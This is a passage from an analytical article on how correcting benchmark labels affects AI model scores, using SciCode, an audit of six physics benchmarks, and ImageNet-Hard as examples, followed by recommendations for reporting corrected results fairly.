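| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

*Steps passed, out of 287.*

Better grading accounts for 20% to 35% of the gain. The rest comes from clearer questions and the new run, and the experiment cannot separate those two. Running the models again on the original questions would have shown how much scores vary by chance.

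The corrected tests also turned some passes into failures. Up to six of these failures per model were legitimate, because the original program had not followed a convention that the corrected question now states. Others occurred only because the corrected test called the program differently.

Across twelve models, the share of problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. The gain is larger than for single steps because one faulty test is enough to fail a whole problem. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. Chance may explain part of this change, since the model had led by only one problem out of 64 and missed fifth place by one, with a single run each time. Hu and colleagues also note that all the reviewers were authors, so nobody outside the project has checked the corrections.

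### Six physics benchmarks

Zhai and colleagues argue that keeping a flawed question can bias an evaluation, whereas excluding a sound one mainly reduces coverage. That holds only if questions are excluded without regard to whether the model failed them. An audit of physics benchmarks shows how much this can matter.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* why leading models scored poorly on physics tests when physicists found them capable in practice. Faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly from Yale, audited six benchmarks and gave each case one of three labels. A benchmark error is a flawed question or a wrong reference answer. A grader error means the question and reference are sound but the checker rejected a correct answer. A model error means the model's answer is wrong.

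| Benchmark | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failures out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | – | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, passed or failed | 21 | – | 5 |
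| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

*Failures are those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. For the last two benchmarks, grader errors could not be counted.*

Only 19 of the 308 cases are model errors, but the model may have made many more mistakes. If a question was flawed, the case counted as a benchmark error even when the model's answer was also wrong. The total also mixes two kinds of audit, because the experts checked questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt regardless of how the model had done. In an appendix that excludes those two benchmarks, 12 of 250 failures are model errors.

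The grader errors are the most clear-cut. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the reference was √6*P*/18. These expressions are equal, but the checker gave the model no credit.

For the first four benchmarks in the table, Ansari and colleagues dropped every question with a benchmark error and reran the models with a new grader. For CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions and dropped one. As a simple check on the effect of dropping questions, the last column below keeps them in the total and counts them all as failures.

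| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Corrected score, counting dropped questions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 45.2% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

*GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts per question. The last column is calculated from the published scores.*

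This check is harsh because a model may well have answered a dropped question correctly. The scores on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and CMT-Benchmark are still far above the originals, but the gains on HLE-Physics and UGPhysics disappear.

HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. To choose questions for the audit, Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions, stopping when the grader accepted an answer. Experts audited only the 98 questions for which the grader accepted no answer, and dropped 86 of them. That left 116 questions, 104 of them unaudited because the grader had accepted an answer.

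The original score came from a separate run, with 382 accepted answers in 808 attempts. After the audit, the model had 365 accepted answers in 464 attempts. The number of accepted answers fell, so the higher score comes entirely from the smaller number of attempts. If the model had no accepted answers on the 86 dropped questions, removing them would have raised the original score to 382/464, or 82%. The published 78.7% is a little lower, probably because the model had passed some of those questions in the original run and because the new run went slightly differently.

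Dropping 86 of the 98 failures at random would have given about the same score, whether or not the dropped questions were sound.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different sets of questions, but reply that the dropped questions are not simply ones the model fails, because it often answered correctly where the reference was wrong. For example, one question asks for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. An arithmetic slip made the reference answer −√2, while the model correctly answered 2 − √2.

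This is a fair point, but it supports replacing those labels, which would have kept the questions in the test and credited the model for each correct answer. Ansari and colleagues do not say how many of the 86 questions the model got right. Its score on the full 202 questions could be anywhere from about 45%, if it got none of the 86 right, to about 88%, if it got them all right. It would need about 68 right to match the published 78.7%. Some of the 86 may have no right answer, and a team can only repair or drop those.

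The reviewers' labels are also less certain than they appear from the totals. Reviewers of the first four benchmarks saw the reference, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. On HLE-Physics, two reviewers gave the same label to 60 of the 84 questions they both checked. In 13 of the 24 conflicts, they disagreed about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. A third review settled these conflicts, but 13 is large compared with the final count of eight model errors.

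The review of CMT-Benchmark, which tests the theory of solids and liquids, gives a better idea of what an audit of failures misses. GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one accepted answer on 36 of the 50 questions and none on the other 14. Thirty questions were flawed, so the model had passed at least 16 of the flawed ones at least once. Experts who checked only the 14 it never passed would have missed those.

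So at least 44% of the questions with an accepted answer were flawed. The rate may differ for the 104 unaudited questions in HLE-Physics, but it would be surprising if all of them were sound. A flawed question does not always produce a shared error, because a model can guess an unstated convention correctly.

The gain on CMT-Benchmark is also easier to interpret because the team used the same grader before and after and dropped only one question. Dropping one failed question would have raised the score only from 61.0% to 62.2%. The rest of the gain comes from repaired questions, corrected references and the new run.

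On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the repairs explain little of the rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The model scored 32.3% in a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and 87.5% after the audit, but it had already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems before they were repaired. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The official answers are secret, so each reviewer had to work out new ones, sometimes with help from AI tools. The model could also use tools in their test, whereas Artificial Analysis runs CritPt without an agent harness, the software that lets a model work with tools over many steps. The problems and grading also differed between the two tests.

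### Adding correct answers or replacing wrong ones

ImageNet-Hard contains images that the classifier CLIP failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, so Guo could re-score models on that half with one of ImageNet's human relabellings. For 32% of these images, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct, because selecting images that a model gets wrong also selects images with wrong labels.

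Guo scored 103 models under two rules. The lenient rule accepts the old label as well as the correct classes. The strict rule accepts only classes that the annotators found in the image.

| Rule | Images | Best model, original answers | Best model, corrected answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% | 8.0 points |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 point |

Under the strict rule, the best model gained credit on 26% of the images it had failed (about 440) and lost credit on 13% of those it had passed (about 400). It lost credit where it had made the same error as the original label, naming a class that was not in the image. These losses cancelled out nearly all of the gain. The 95% interval for the net change was −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the model may not have gained at all. The lenient rule cannot remove credit for shared errors, so it has the same upward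 bias as discrepant resolution.

The strict rule covers fewer images because it leaves out 697 that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. No answer can be right for these, but the model had matched the old label on 50.8% of them. Guo first compared the strict score on 4,767 images with the original score on all 5,464, which made the gain look like 2.7 points. About 1.7 of those points came from dropping the 697 images, so each row of the table uses the same images for both scores.

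Rankings changed less than the scores did. Under the strict rule, the top ten models moved by at most two places.

### Unfairness between models

A partial correction can be unfair even if every new label is right. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Model A repeats 20 of these errors and gives the true answer in the other 40 cases. Model B gives the true answer in all 60. Each model is right on 900 of the 940 cases with correct labels. Reviewers then check every case where A disagrees with the label, and they make no mistakes.

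| Labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 90% |
| Corrected only where A disagreed | 96% | 94% |
| All 60 corrected | 94% | 96% |

The reviewers find the 40 wrong labels that A disagreed with. Correcting them raises both models' scores equally, so A keeps its two-point lead. The reviewers never see the 20 wrong labels that A agreed with, where B is right but is still marked wrong. A therefore appears to be two points ahead of B when it is actually two points behind.

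HLE-Physics may show a similar effect. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 started with 382, 380 and 380 accepted answers, respectively. The experts then dropped only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Fall in accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 17 |
| Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.6% | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 42 |

GPT-5.6-Sol should lose the fewest accepted answers, because it had few on the dropped questions. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since all three corrected scores come from new runs.

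Correcting labels can also favor the models that suggested the corrections. For part of ImageNet-Hard, Guo had two AI judges choose among alternative labels proposed by three classifiers. With the corrected labels, those classifiers' scores rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.7 for other top models.

To compare two models fairly, reviewers can check every case where the two give different answers. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. In the example, the models differ on the 20 errors that only A repeats and on at most 80 other cases, so checking at most 100 cases is enough to show that B is two points better.

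With many models, the number of cases where at least two differ can become very large. Labels corrected for an earlier group of models may also be unfair to a later model, because nobody has checked the cases where only the later model disagrees with the label. A random sample of all cases, or a weighted sample that includes agreements, works for every model, including those released after the review.

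### Reporting the results

Guo recommends publishing the original and corrected scores together. Both should cover the same cases. If the team dropped any, it should also publish the original outputs' score on the remaining cases. On HLE-Physics, that figure would have shown how much of the rise in scores came from dropping questions. If the team repaired questions, it can grade the old outputs with the corrected tests before rerunning the models, as Hu and colleagues did.

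The report also needs the full table of verdicts, including "neither right", "both acceptable" and "undecidable". Reviewers should judge the label and the output separately, so that a wrong label does not hide a wrong output. The table should show how many agreements they checked and how many shared errors they found. If they checked none, the report should say so and call the corrected score an upper limit, or a score on the remaining cases if the team dropped some.

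*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a medical study cited earlier, is a good model for this table. The new test reported 79 detections that the comparison methods had not, and further testing supported 76 of them. The new test also missed 20 organisms that had grown in culture. Further testing supported the culture in 14 of those cases and the new test in two. The study lists these findings for each organism, along with the cases it could not settle.

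The team should also explain how it chose the cases, including which models' outputs determined the selection, how many attempts those models had, and whether the published scores come from the same run. "We reviewed the failures" could refer to questions that a model failed once or five times in a row, and the share of faulty labels may be very different in the two groups. The team should also name any models that proposed corrections or helped the reviewers.

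Finally, a corrected benchmark needs a new version number and a record of every change. Hu and colleagues published each correction to SciCode with the reason for it, so anyone who disagrees with one can reverse it and recalculate the score. CritPt's developers have since released a revised version. Artificial Analysis keeps its results on the original 70 problems, where the best score is 35.7%, on a separate page so that readers will not mistake a change in the test for progress by the models.
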